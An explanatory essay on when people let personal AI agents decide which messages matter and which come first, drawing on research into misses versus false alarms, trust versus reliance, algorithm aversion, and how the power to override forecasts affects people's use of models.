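# When People Will Let Personal AI Agents Judge What Is Relevant and What Comes First

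## What it means to hand over relevance and priority

A personal AI agent, or personal agent, is an AI system with access to one person's accounts that sorts incoming items, sends alerts and sometimes acts on that person's behalf. It reads those items before the person does and makes two kinds of decision. A relevance judgment is a decision about whether an item deserves the person's attention. A priority judgment is a decision about which relevant items come first or are worth an interruption. Secretaries and newspaper editors have long made both kinds of judgment for other people.

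Meta says that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up its personal agent, Muse, in the six weeks after its release on 8 September 2026, and that a quarter of them use it daily (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Muse and OpenAI's rival agent, Dot, can read emails and calendar events, and some agents also report phone notifications (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*).

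### Four degrees of delegation

An inbox might receive 100 messages a day, of which 10 matter to its owner. The owner can let an agent reorder the messages, summarise them, hide them, or act on them.

If the agent only reorders the messages, all 100 stay in the list. An owner who scrolls far enough will find a tax notice that the agent wrongly ranked seventieth, and will see the mistake. But for an owner who never scrolls past the first screen, ranking the notice seventieth has practically the same effect as hiding it.

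When an agent summarises a message from a landlord, the owner reads the agent's wording instead of the landlord's. The owner still sees that the landlord wrote, and can open the original if the summary looks odd. But a summary can leave out the landlord's deadline for a reply without looking odd, and the owner will then discover the omission only by opening the message.

A message the agent hides may still be in a folder, but the owner has no cue to look for it. The screen looks the same whether the agent hid 90 worthless messages or 89 worthless messages and a job offer.

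An agent acts when it replies, declines meetings, buys or deletes. The owner tends to find out about a wrong reply, because it leaves a copy in the sent folder and usually puzzles the recipient, but by then it is too late to stop it. A wrong deletion is harder to notice because it also hides the item. If the agent asks first, the owner can catch a mistake before it happens. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that checks with its owner before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and that keeps a record of everything it has done and plans to do.

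The agents that can do the most damage are therefore not always the ones whose damage is hardest to notice. An agent that sends mail can do more harm than one that only hides it, but its owner is more likely to find out.

In practice people mix the degrees. The programmer Martin Fowler, in *Agentic Email* (2026), passed on reports of people whose agents read all their email, choose which messages to ignore, draft some replies for approval and send others alone. Fowler worried about security, because strangers could manipulate an agent that reads their messages and can also send mail. One person he spoke to had dealt with this by giving the agent read-only access and no internet connection, so that it could only leave drafts in a text file for a human to review. This is a sensible way to prevent wrong actions, but it doesn't catch wrong omissions, because the owner reviews only the agent's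 drafts and not the messages it ignored.

The usual ways of grading automation have a similar gap. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents into five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. Near the observer end, the user is an approver, whom the agent consults when it fails, meets a high risk or needs permission. The paper raises the problem of users who stop paying attention and approve requests without thinking. A scale like this suits agents that take actions, but hardly anyone would think to require approval when an agent leaves out a message.

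An older scheme from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) better describes handing over relevance and priority. It divides the functions a machine can take over into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Sorting an inbox is mostly acquiring and analysing information, well before anything that looks like a decision. They also observed that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. The owner of a sorted inbox has less mail to read but now has to monitor the sorter.

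### One day in the inbox

Now suppose the agent hides messages it judges irrelevant. Of the day's 100 messages, it shows 14, of which 9 matter, and hides 86, of which 1 matters.

| | Mattered | Did not matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Hidden | 1 | 85 | 86 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The important message that the agent hid is a miss, and the 5 unimportant messages that it showed as important are false alarms. The agent found 9 of the 10 important messages (90%), and 9 of the 14 messages it showed were important (64%).

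The owner can work out the 64% by supper, simply by reading the 14 messages. The 90% is out of reach, because it requires knowing that there were 10 important messages and the owner has seen 9. All 5 false alarms are on the screen, and the miss is not. (A single figure for accuracy would be worse than either percentage. The agent judged 94 messages out of 100 correctly, but an agent that hid the entire inbox would score 90.)

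This matters most when the owner compares agents. Suppose a stricter agent shows only 8 messages a day, of which 7 matter. The owner is delighted because false alarms drop from 5 a day to 1 and the share of shown messages that matter rises to 88%, but misses rise from 1 a day to 3. A looser agent might show 30 messages, including all 10 that matter. Its owner would have to sort through 20 false alarms and might well switch it off, even though it missed nothing important. An owner who judges by what is on the screen will rank the three agents in the reverse order of how well they find important mail.

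Spot-checking the hidden messages catches few misses. If the agent wrongly hides one message a day, an owner who reads 10 of the day's 86 hidden messages at random has a 12% chance of finding it, and so would find one every eight or nine days. Reading all 86 would always find it, but would undo the delegation. Otherwise, the owner learns of a miss when the sender calls to ask why there was no answer, so the owner hears about the ones with persistent senders.

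### Errors that people see

*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested how the two errors affect people who can see both. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while reporting whenever a hard-to-read gauge left its safe range. Some had an automated aid that alerted them to these failures. Two versions of the aid were each right on 60% of the 80 trials. One raised 32 false alarms but caught every failure, and the other missed 32 of the 40 failures but raised no false alarms.

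Students whose aid missed failures still acted on every correct alert, but they stopped relying on its silence. By watching the gauge themselves, they caught 95% of the failures it missed. Students whose aid raised false alarms acted on only 35% of those alarms. They also steered worse while the aid was silent, which Dixon and colleagues took as a sign that they were watching the gauge even then, although this aid never missed a failure. So false alarms made students less likely to act on alerts and to rely on silence, while misses reduced only their reliance on silence. Students with the false-alarming aid were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with the aid that missed failures.

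Those groups were small, and their aids were far less accurate than the agent in the example. More importantly, the experimenters told the students in advance which way their aid would err, and after every 30-second trial the screen flashed green or red to show whether they had responded correctly. An inbox owner gets that feedback only for false alarms. The students caught 95% of the failures their aid missed, but their vigilance depended on knowing there were failures to catch. An owner who has never noticed a miss has no reason to be that vigilant. Owners would probably complain about false alarms and say little about misses, which would push the designer to set the threshold so that the agent shows less.

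### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that the agent will judge well, while reliance is acting on the agent's judgment without checking it. Trust is an attitude, so researchers measure it by asking people; reliance is a behaviour, so they measure it by watching what people do. For the inbox, researchers could ask the owner how well the agent finds important mail, and separately count how often the owner opens the folder of hidden messages.

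How much an owner trusts an agent does not fully determine how much they rely on it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people use automated systems, described a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust comes early in the chain, and factors such as workload, lack of time, or the effort of switching the machine on can still affect what people do. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) likewise lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons, apart from trust, that people rely on a system. An owner with 400 unread messages may let the agent sort them despite thinking poorly of it, while another who thinks highly of the agent may still read everything out of habit.

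Questionnaires can even predict the opposite of what people do. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a scale meant to identify people who are complacent about automation. When the automated aid's reliability was constant, people who scored as more complacent detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored as less complacent detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do. A survey finding that people trust their agents is therefore weak evidence about whether they check the agents' work.

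People overtrust a system when they rely on it more than its accuracy on the task warrants, and undertrust it when they rely on it less than that. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

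How much trust 90% warrants depends on the mail. If a glance at each hidden message takes five seconds, checking the whole pile takes about seven minutes a day. That is well worth the time if the typical miss is a court deadline, but not if it is an invitation to lunch. The answer also depends on the kind of message. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for trust that attaches to a particular function of a machine rather than to the whole. An owner might reasonably let the agent dispose of receipts unread and still look through everything it hid from unknown senders.

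The same group of people can make both errors. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with help from two AI systems. The teams missed 3.9% of their chances to be helped, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. Both rates were much higher in some situations. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to take correct advice 64.5% of the time. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams that had started with the right one gave it up more than 10% of the time. People seem to treat agreement, either between an AI and themselves or between two AIs, as a strong sign that an answer is right.

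Research of this kind defines good reliance as accepting correct advice, rejecting incorrect advice, and being able to tell which is which. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured such reliance and argued that trust scores do not show whether people achieve it. This standard fits an inbox badly because it assumes that people can see the advice and weigh it. The owner of the inbox can weigh the 14 messages on the screen, but can only choose a general policy of looking or not looking at the other 86. Participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were also novices at the task, whereas the owner of an inbox knows better than anyone else what matters in it.

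That knowledge gives owners a reason to prefer their own judgment, but sometimes they will be wrong to do so. Algorithm aversion is choosing a human's judgment, or one's own, over an algorithm's that is at least as accurate, a pattern psychologists have produced in forecasting experiments. An owner shows it by finding 8 of the 10 important messages when sorting by hand, yet dropping an agent that finds 9 because it once flagged a shoe sale as urgent. The owner doesn't see their own 2 misses or the agent's 1, and so never compares the two error rates. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency, giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. An owner shows it by responding at once to a message the agent has marked urgent, after ignoring the same mark from a human assistant.

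Owners also have some power to override the agent, which means changing, rejecting or stopping what it decided. For instance, they can move a message back to the top, refuse a draft or switch the agent off. But they can't use this power on a hidden message until they learn that it exists.

People have delegated judgments like these in many settings, from laboratory forecasting tasks to the agents on sale in late 2026. For each, we can ask why people handed the judgment over or took it back, and what failure followed.

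## Forecasting experiments: how seeing errors changes trust

Psychologists have mostly used forecasts to study how people choose between human and machine judgment, because anyone can score a forecast once the outcome is known. Statistical formulas have done well in these comparisons since the 1950s. A 2000 review of 136 studies of human health and behaviour found that formulas beat human forecasters by about 10% on average. Yet people who must choose between the two often choose the human.

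Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this pattern in *Algorithm Aversion* and proposed that people turn against a machine when they see it make mistakes. In their example, a driver leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. Very few drivers would stop trusting their own judgment after this, but if a GPS had suggested the detour, many would hesitate to follow its directions next time.

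### Betting on a model or on a person

In the first of their five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of a business school admissions officer. They received eight facts about each of the real past applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, and used them to forecast how well the applicant had done, as a percentile among classmates. The researchers told participants that thoughtful analysts had built a statistical model for the same job, using the same facts and the records of hundreds of past students.

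The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the applicant's true percentile after each. A second group saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the true percentiles. A third group made its own forecasts and also saw the model's. The control group made no practice forecasts and saw none from the model.

Everyone then chose whose forecasts would determine their pay for ten more applicants, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. Participants could not use the model for only some applicants or adjust its forecasts. Later experiments showed that being able to adjust them makes a difference.

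| Study | Participants | What they forecast | The model's rival | Model's average error | Human's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | Students' percentile | Oneself | 22.1 | 26.6 |
| 2 | 206 | Students' percentile | Oneself | 22.6 | 28.6 |
| 3a | 410 | States' rank | Oneself | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| 3b | 1,036 | States' rank | Oneself | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 354 | Students' percentile | Another participant | 22.0 | 26.6 |

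In Study 2, everyone saw both forecasters, and the researchers varied the payment for accuracy. Studies 3a and 3b moved online and used a different task, ranking US states by number of departing airline passengers. Participants made ten practice forecasts, then bet on one more.

The model was the better bet in every study. In Study 1, its forecasts would have earned the average participant $1.78, against $1.38 for their own. But participants who had watched the model forecast were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. The share choosing the model was lower among people who had watched both forecasters than among people who had never watched the model, by roughly 40 percentage points in Study 1, 13 in Study 3a, 16 in Study 3b and 24 in Study 4. These gaps are estimated from the paper's significance tests, assuming that about half of all participants chose the model. Watching the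 human forecaster err did not significantly reduce the share who chose the human.

Across the five studies, 83% of the people who watched both forecasters saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it. The difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, but not in Study 3a. Dietvorst and colleagues had found weaker results in some earlier, similar studies, so they repeated Study 3a with more than a thousand people. The effect seems real, but its size varies a lot between settings.

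The rejection was also far from complete. In Study 3b, among participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not watched it forecast bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo, in WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015), doubted that "aversion" was the right word, since people can prefer one thing without disliking the other. They may believe they have information the model lacks, such as what sort of person picks a given degree subject. That belief was usually mistaken in the experiment, but the owner of an inbox often has better grounds for it.

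Study 2 adds a reason to expect owners to keep deciding for themselves what matters. Some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much easier target than within 5. They were less likely to choose the model, and their other answers suggest this was because they had more confidence in their own forecasts than other participants did, rather than less confidence in the model's. People tend to keep a task that feels easy, and most people find it easy to tell which of their own messages matter.

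### Whether the same mistake costs a machine more

The claim that people forgive humans more readily than machines is based mainly on how confident participants said they were. These are the averages from Study 1, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

| | Saw neither | Saw own forecasts | Saw the model's | Saw both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the model | 3.04 | 3.17 | 2.49 | 2.63 |
| Confidence in oneself | 2.70 | 2.47 | 2.60 | 2.66 |

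People's confidence in the model fell by about half a point after they saw it perform. Their confidence in themselves fell by less than a quarter of a point after they saw themselves do worse than the model, and that drop could be due to chance. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4.

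The human forecaster was the participant in three of the four studies and a stranger in Study 4, so some of the apparent leniency towards humans may be people's leniency towards themselves. This matters for personal agents because an owner who stops using one will usually go back to sorting the mail alone.

None of the studies showed people the same mistake from a human and from a machine. They compared whole records, and the human's record was worse, which makes it more striking that people lost less confidence in the human. But participants had also started with much higher expectations of the model, which explains at least part of their larger loss of confidence in it. In Study 3b, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to place 17 themselves. The actual figures were 6 and 2. People who had seen the model's forecasts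 expected 15 from it, and people who had seen only their own expected 8 from themselves, so both expectations fell by about half.

Expectations also differ between people. In *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence*, a study of investment choices, participants on average expected about the same returns from human-run and algorithm-run funds. Those who expected more from the human-run funds were less willing to follow the algorithm.

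Disappointment can't fully explain the preference for the human, though. After watching the model, participants in the 2015 studies were about as confident in it as in the human, but most still bet on the human. Even among those who rated the two forecasters equally, a majority chose the human, so the model had to be rated clearly higher to be chosen.

Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, list this uneven forgiveness as one of five causes of algorithm aversion, alongside a wish to stay in charge, moral unease, faith in human experts' special knowledge, and ignorance of why algorithms do well. They add that people forgive humans partly out of necessity, because a patient whose doctor got the last diagnosis wrong still needs a doctor for the next illness. Similarly, an owner who deletes an inbox agent after a bad week still has to rely on their own judgment.

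Participants also believed that humans would learn from their mistakes and get better with practice, while the model would not. That was a reasonable belief about the 2015 model, because a forecaster that follows a fixed rule is likely to repeat its errors. It seems less reasonable for an agent that changes how it sorts mail when its owner corrects it. Dietvorst has suggested that people may give learning systems more credit, but he had not tested the idea, according to *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, an article from his business school, Chicago Booth.

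### Small errors and large ones

In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) reported nine studies with 4,820 participants and found that each further unit of forecasting error bothers people less than the one before, which they call diminishing sensitivity to error. For example, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels bigger than the difference between being off by 10 and by 12. The findings suggest that a machine's worst errors are not the main reason people abandon it.

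Two forecasters predict the next day's temperature. The steady one is always off by 1 degree. The erratic one is exactly right half the time and off by 2 degrees the other half, so both are off by 1 degree on average. Suppose an error of e degrees annoys a person by e^a, where the exponent a describes how that person reacts to error. The steady forecaster causes an average annoyance of 1 for any a, because 1 raised to any power is 1. The erratic forecaster causes an average annoyance of 2^a/2.

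| Exponent a | Steady forecaster | Erratic forecaster | Who annoys less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 | Erratic |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Steady |

Anyone with an exponent below 1, which means diminishing sensitivity to error, will prefer the erratic forecaster. Statisticians commonly build models to minimise squared error, which means an exponent of 2. This tends to produce steady forecasters with few large errors, even though users would rather have more exact hits.

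Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, ran almost exactly this comparison. Over 20 practice rounds, 501 people predicted the output of a "number machine" from three inputs, and saw a model's prediction and the right answer each time. For half of them, the model was always off by 1. For the rest, it was off by 0 or by 2, equally often. They then chose whether their own prediction or the model's would decide a bonus of up to $1, which fell by 10 cents for each unit of error. Using either version of the model would earn them 90 cents on average. Only 36% of those whose model was always off by 1 chose to use it, compared with 51% of those whose model's error varied.

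The pattern of errors therefore changed the choice of about 15 in every 100 people, even though the average error was the same. Still, only half of the people shown the more popular version chose to use it. The participants' own predictions were off by 1.77 on average, and only 11 of the 501 had beaten the model during practice.

People will also give up some exact answers to avoid large errors. In another of the 2025 studies, 504 people chose between two models after ten rounds. One was always off by 1. The other was exactly right twice, off by 4 four times and off by 8 four times, for an average error of 4.8. People chose the steady model 92% of the time. Under the formula above, a person would prefer the other model only with an exponent below about 0.13, which means caring about almost nothing except exact hits, and hardly anyone seems to be that extreme.

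When Dietvorst asked people directly how happy they would be with a prediction, the first unit of error lowered their ratings by 2.3 points on a nine-point scale, and each later unit lowered them by about 1 point at most. For bets on a die, where a close guess is no better than a distant one, the first unit lowered ratings by more than 5 points and later units barely changed them. How people react to small errors thus depends on whether being close seems to matter in the task.

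Diminishing sensitivity to error makes people less willing to use algorithms for unpredictable tasks, where even the best possible algorithm is seldom exactly right. Dietvorst and Bharti gave people tasks that involved different amounts of chance. As chance increased, more people preferred their own forecasts, even among those who recognised that the algorithm was better on average. The two argue in *A Cloudy Future*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the research, that waiting for better technology will not solve the problem because no technology can remove chance.

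This explanation only partly fits the 2015 results. If people simply wanted the best odds of a perfect forecast, those who thought the model had better odds should have bet on it. In the airline studies, every group that answered both questions gave the model better odds than themselves, including groups that had seen it err, yet many participants still bet on themselves. Small errors do reduce trust, but people also seem to hold errors against a machine for some reason other than their size.

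### Failures at easy tasks

One such reason may be that some mistakes look stupid. In *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids*, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) gave people an automated aid for spotting targets. For some people, the aid failed only on targets that were hard to see; for others, it failed on easy ones. Those who saw it fail on easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the hard ones, where they could have used its help. People reasonably doubt that a colleague who fails at something simple can manage something difficult, but the same reasoning can mislead them about machines, because what is difficult for a machine differs from what is difficult for a person.

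Anthis, Cha and colleagues (April 2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this idea with generative AI, which is known for failing at simple things while succeeding at hard ones. They recruited 577 American adults online. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written instructions and earned 10 cents for each correct guess about whether it would succeed. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten. Half of the participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and the other half saw it fail on the most complex. Everyone then saw a summary of how often it had failed.

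To measure reliance, the experiment then showed participants new diagrams and had them bid for the chance to have the tool draw each one from their own instructions, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. A computer picked a random price. If the bid was at least as high as the price, the participant paid the price and used the tool; otherwise they could not use it. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth. Participants did not learn whether their attempts had succeeded until the end, so their bids reflected only what they had seen in the demonstration.

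The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. A participant who took the tool's success rate at face value and didn't mind risk would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. By that standard, people bid far too little for the best version of the tool and slightly too little for the worst. Their bids fell by 6 cents between the best version and the worst, while the tool's expected value fell by 20, so they reacted less to errors than the success rates justified and did not appear to abandon the tool after a few mistakes. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions and may have doubted their ability to do it well.

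Participants who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, not significantly less than the 25 cents bid by those who had seen errors on hard ones. But among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five errors on easy diagrams bid significantly less than those who saw five on hard ones. The researchers had not predicted this and found it while exploring the data. It makes sense, though, because people who follow AI have often heard that it fails at simple things and so learn little from seeing it happen.

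The easy errors did affect opinions. Participants rated how useful they expected AI to be before and after the task, and easy errors lowered their ratings more than hard ones did. Anthis and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people also rated a system as less accurate when it failed at something easy. So an easy error may lower trust without much changing reliance. An owner whose agent marks a shoe sale as urgent might think less of the agent but keep using it.

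The 2026 experiment does not overturn the findings of 2015 or 2006, because its design was different. It included no human rival, so it could not show whether people would have judged a person less harshly for the same errors. Every participant saw the tool fail at least once, so it could not measure the effect of the first failure, which may be the largest. In the 2006 experiment, by contrast, participants were looking for the targets themselves, so they could plainly see when the tool failed on an easy one. The owner of an inbox can likewise see the error when an agent puts an obvious advertisement at the top.

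Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can tolerate a machine's odd mistakes if they understand the pattern. People rely on calculators, for example, even though calculators can't hold a conversation. An older experiment lends this some support. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, found that people initially trusted an automated aid but came to distrust even a reliable one after seeing it err, unless they had been told why it might err. The explanation raised both trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted.

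An agent could easily offer such explanations, for example by noting that it flagged the shoe sale because the subject line said "final notice". The owner would probably forgive the false alarm, but would know no more about what the agent had hidden and might check less often.

### From forecasts to priorities

Priority judgments can be wrong by degrees, as forecasts can. Suppose one agent always puts the day's most important message second on the list, while another puts it first on half the days and third on the rest. If owners react like the 2025 participants, more of them will keep the second agent. The choice matters little, because reading down to the third message takes seconds. A ranking error does harm when it pushes a message below the part of the list the owner reads. An owner who dislikes seeing the wrong message on top has no particular reason to notice that error. Relevance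 judgments are more like the die, since the agent either shows a message or hides it.

A bigger difference is who supplies the right answer. The forecasting participants learned each student's true percentile from an outside record, and most of those who saw both forecasters saw the model win. Inbox owners have no such record. They judge the agent's ranking by their own opinion, so the agent looks wrong wherever the two disagree. They see it outperform them only occasionally, when it brings up something they would have skipped but later needed. People who watched the model win were still reluctant to bet on it, so owners will probably be at least as reluctant to rely on an agent they rarely see outperform them, however accurate it is.

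That applies to false alarms, while misses have the opposite effect. Dietvorst and colleagues wrote optimistically that people will be much more willing to use algorithms "when they do not see algorithms err". This was good news for their model, because it was better than the people choosing. But people who had seen no forecasts did not know that, and would have trusted a worse model just as readily. The same is true of an owner who does not see most of their agent's mistakes.

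Owners sometimes discover an agent's miss, perhaps weeks later, when the deadline has passed. The experiments give little guidance on how they would react, because participants saw errors immediately and repeatedly, and stood to lose a few dollars at most. Someone who has just found a job offer in the hidden folder would probably lose much more trust in the agent than someone who found a mild miss, although diminishing sensitivity would imply only a small difference.

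## Adjustable forecasts: what the power to override does

In the 2015 experiments, people had to accept all of a model's forecasts or none. Few tools outside a laboratory work that way. A driver can ignore one instruction from a GPS and follow the rest. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would use an imperfect model more often if they could change its forecasts. They knew from earlier research that people's adjustments often make a model's forecasts worse, but thought the loss of accuracy might be acceptable if the option to adjust persuaded people to use the model at all.

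### How much control people want

In the first study, 288 people in a university laboratory forecast the percentile scores of 20 real high school students on a standardised maths test. They had nine facts about each student and learned that a model using the same facts was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They could earn up to $5, depending on their accuracy.

One group had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's, which they could not change. In a second group, anyone who chose the model could move each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles. In a third, anyone who chose the model could replace 10 of its 20 forecasts with any numbers they liked. People in a fourth group did not have to choose. They all saw the model's forecasts and could use them as much or as little as they wanted.

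The second study, with 816 people online, tested smaller limits.

| Study | What people could do to the model's forecasts | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 32% |
| 1 | Replace 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| 1 | Move each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| 2 | Nothing | 47% |
| 2 | Move each by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| 2 | Move each by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 2 | Move each by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

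Cutting the limit from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference to how many people chose the model. Nor did people use all the freedom they had. Those with a limit of 10 moved the forecasts by 5 on average, which suggests that people with a limit of 2 would have gone straight to the maximum. Instead they moved the forecasts by 1.33. People apparently wanted some say in the forecast, and didn't much mind how little. (Nobody tested a limit of 1 percentile, or of 20, so the pattern may not hold outside this range.)

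A limit of 2 percentiles leaves almost no room to correct a model that is off by an average of 17.5. If people moved every forecast by 1.33 percentiles in the right direction, without overshooting, the average error would fall only to about 16.2. If they always moved it in the wrong direction, the average error would rise to about 18.8.

Persuading people to use the model matters more. In the third study, people who relied on their own forecasts were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, and people who used the model's forecasts unchanged were off by 18.2. If those figures also held in Study 2, the average error would be 21.5 in a group where 47% used the model and 20.2 in a group where 68% did. Even if everyone in the second group adjusted every forecast in the wrong direction, its average error would be about 21.1, still better than the first group's. In the actual results of both studies,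 people who could adjust the model made smaller errors than people who could not, because more of them used it.

The third study also tested whether this willingness lasts after people see the model err, which tends to make them abandon it. The 818 participants made two rounds of ten forecasts. In the first round, the researchers assigned the method. Half of the participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could change them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could change them freely. Participants who could make changes were more satisfied with their method, and those with a limit were about as satisfied as those without one.

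Everyone then learned how far off their first-round forecasts had been and chose a method for the second round. More than 80% of each group chose to use the model in some way. Among people who had been able to change its forecasts, 30% now chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12% of people who had been forced to do so in the first round. Having had the power to override the model seems to have made people more willing to give it up. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest the difference could also arise because people forced to use the model made no forecasts of their own in the first round, and so never found out how bad they were at it.

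| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, moved by up to 10 percentiles | 17.90 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.20 |
| Model, changed freely | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.50 |

People chose their own methods, so some of the differences may come from who chose which method. But the researchers randomly assigned people to be offered either the limited version or the free one, and those offered the limited version did better. The limit helped by keeping people close to the model. It didn't make them better than the model, since the difference between 17.90 and 18.20 could easily be chance.

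People also want a say when the forecasts come from another person. In a further experiment, the share of people willing to use another participant's forecasts rose from 21% to 41% when they could adjust them by up to 5 percentiles. For a model's forecasts, the share rose from 46% to 69%, a similar gain. People may dislike committing to any adviser they know is imperfect.

This predicts that owners will accept a personal agent's ranking more readily if they can move a message up or down the list, even if they seldom do. This would hold whether the agent ranks messages well or poorly.

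### Control over the method, and seeing how it works

People can also have a say earlier, while someone is building the model. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also titled *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, called this process control and compared it with outcome control, a say over how the model's predictions affect the decision. They recruited paid participants for their experiments through the websites MTurk and Prolific.

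They only partly replicated the outcome-control result and reported problems with reproducibility. In the tests of process control, people were less averse to a model when they could choose the algorithm used to train it, but not when they could choose the factors it took into account. This is odd, because most people have views on which facts about a student matter and hardly anyone has views on training algorithms. Giving people both process and outcome control reduced aversion no more than giving them either one alone.

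That last finding fits the idea that a little control is enough and more adds nothing. But one form of process control failed, so not every kind of control is enough, and the partial replication is a reason not to treat the 2016 percentages as constants. Even in the original studies, the share of people who accepted an unchangeable model varied from 32% in the laboratory to 47% online.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, replicated the result more clearly with a different task. They also tested showing people how the model works, a popular alternative to giving them control. Their 280 participants predicted how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour, based on the time, the type of day and four facts about the weather. Demand averaged 190 bicycles an hour, and participants learned that the model was off by about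 80 on average.

The model was of a kind that people can inspect completely. It started from a baseline and added a separate amount for each factor:

prediction = baseline + f₁(temperature) + f₂(humidity) + f₃(wind speed) + f₄(weather) + f₅(time of day) + f₆(type of day)

Each f fits on a small chart as a curve or a set of bars, so six charts show everything the model does. Roughly half the participants saw the charts. Separately, the researchers varied how much people could change the model's predictions: not at all, by up to 50 bicycles, or freely.

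Of those who could make limited changes, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% of those who could make none. The charts made little difference: 63.9% of the people who saw them chose the model, and 60.2% of those who did not. (The group that could change predictions freely had no choice to make, as in the 2016 study.)

| Average error, in bicycles | Saw the charts | Did not see them |
|---|---|---|
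| No changes allowed | 121.6 | 137.0 |
| Changes of up to 50 | 105.8 | 113.4 |
| Free changes | 96.6 | 102.7 |

People who saw the charts made smaller errors in every row, but the difference could be due to chance. Bohlen and colleagues calculated that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect this small. They showed the charts only once, before people made their choice, and did not check whether anyone had studied them. Transparency may help a little, but the experiment gives no reason to think it could replace control.

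Transparency does not always reduce aversion to algorithms. At the fashion company Tapestry, employees who decide how many items to send to each store received recommendations from one of two algorithms. According to MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?*, they were less averse to the one they could not interpret. This may be because people who can follow an algorithm's reasoning can also find fault with it. An agent that explains each ranking may likewise give its owner more to dispute.

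The bicycle results differ from the 2016 ones in one respect. People who could change the predictions freely had the lowest errors, although their lead over people with a limit was not statistically significant. This is partly because everyone in the free group saw the model's predictions, while people in the other groups who turned the model down had to work without them. Another reason may be that some people improved on the predictions. Of the 280 participants, 68 beat the model, and 67 of those had access to its predictions. Some will have been lucky, since each made only 20 predictions, but it remains possible that overrides sometimes correct real mistakes.

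### When overrides correct mistakes

Suppose a person moves a forecast by d percentiles, and moves it in the right direction with probability p. As long as the change doesn't overshoot the truth, the error falls by d with probability p and rises by d with probability 1 − p. On average it changes by

(1 − p)d − pd = (1 − 2p)d

This is negative, meaning the forecast improves, only if p is above one half. If the person overshoots, p must be higher still, because even a change in the right direction does harm if it is more than twice the original error. To do better than a coin toss, the person has to know something the model has not used.

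In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave the same task of forecasting maths scores to 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, who had no extra information. Participants chose between forecasts from a model and forecasts from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. When they had to accept the forecasts unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the forecasts raised this by 7 percentage points, so the power to override again made people more willing to use the model.

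Letting people change the forecasts also made the results slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. People changed 63% of the forecasts, so they weren't lazily approving everything. But they adjusted 64% of the better forecasts and 60% of the worst quarter, which were off by at least 26 percentiles. When they did adjust one of the worst forecasts, they moved it by less than they moved the better ones.

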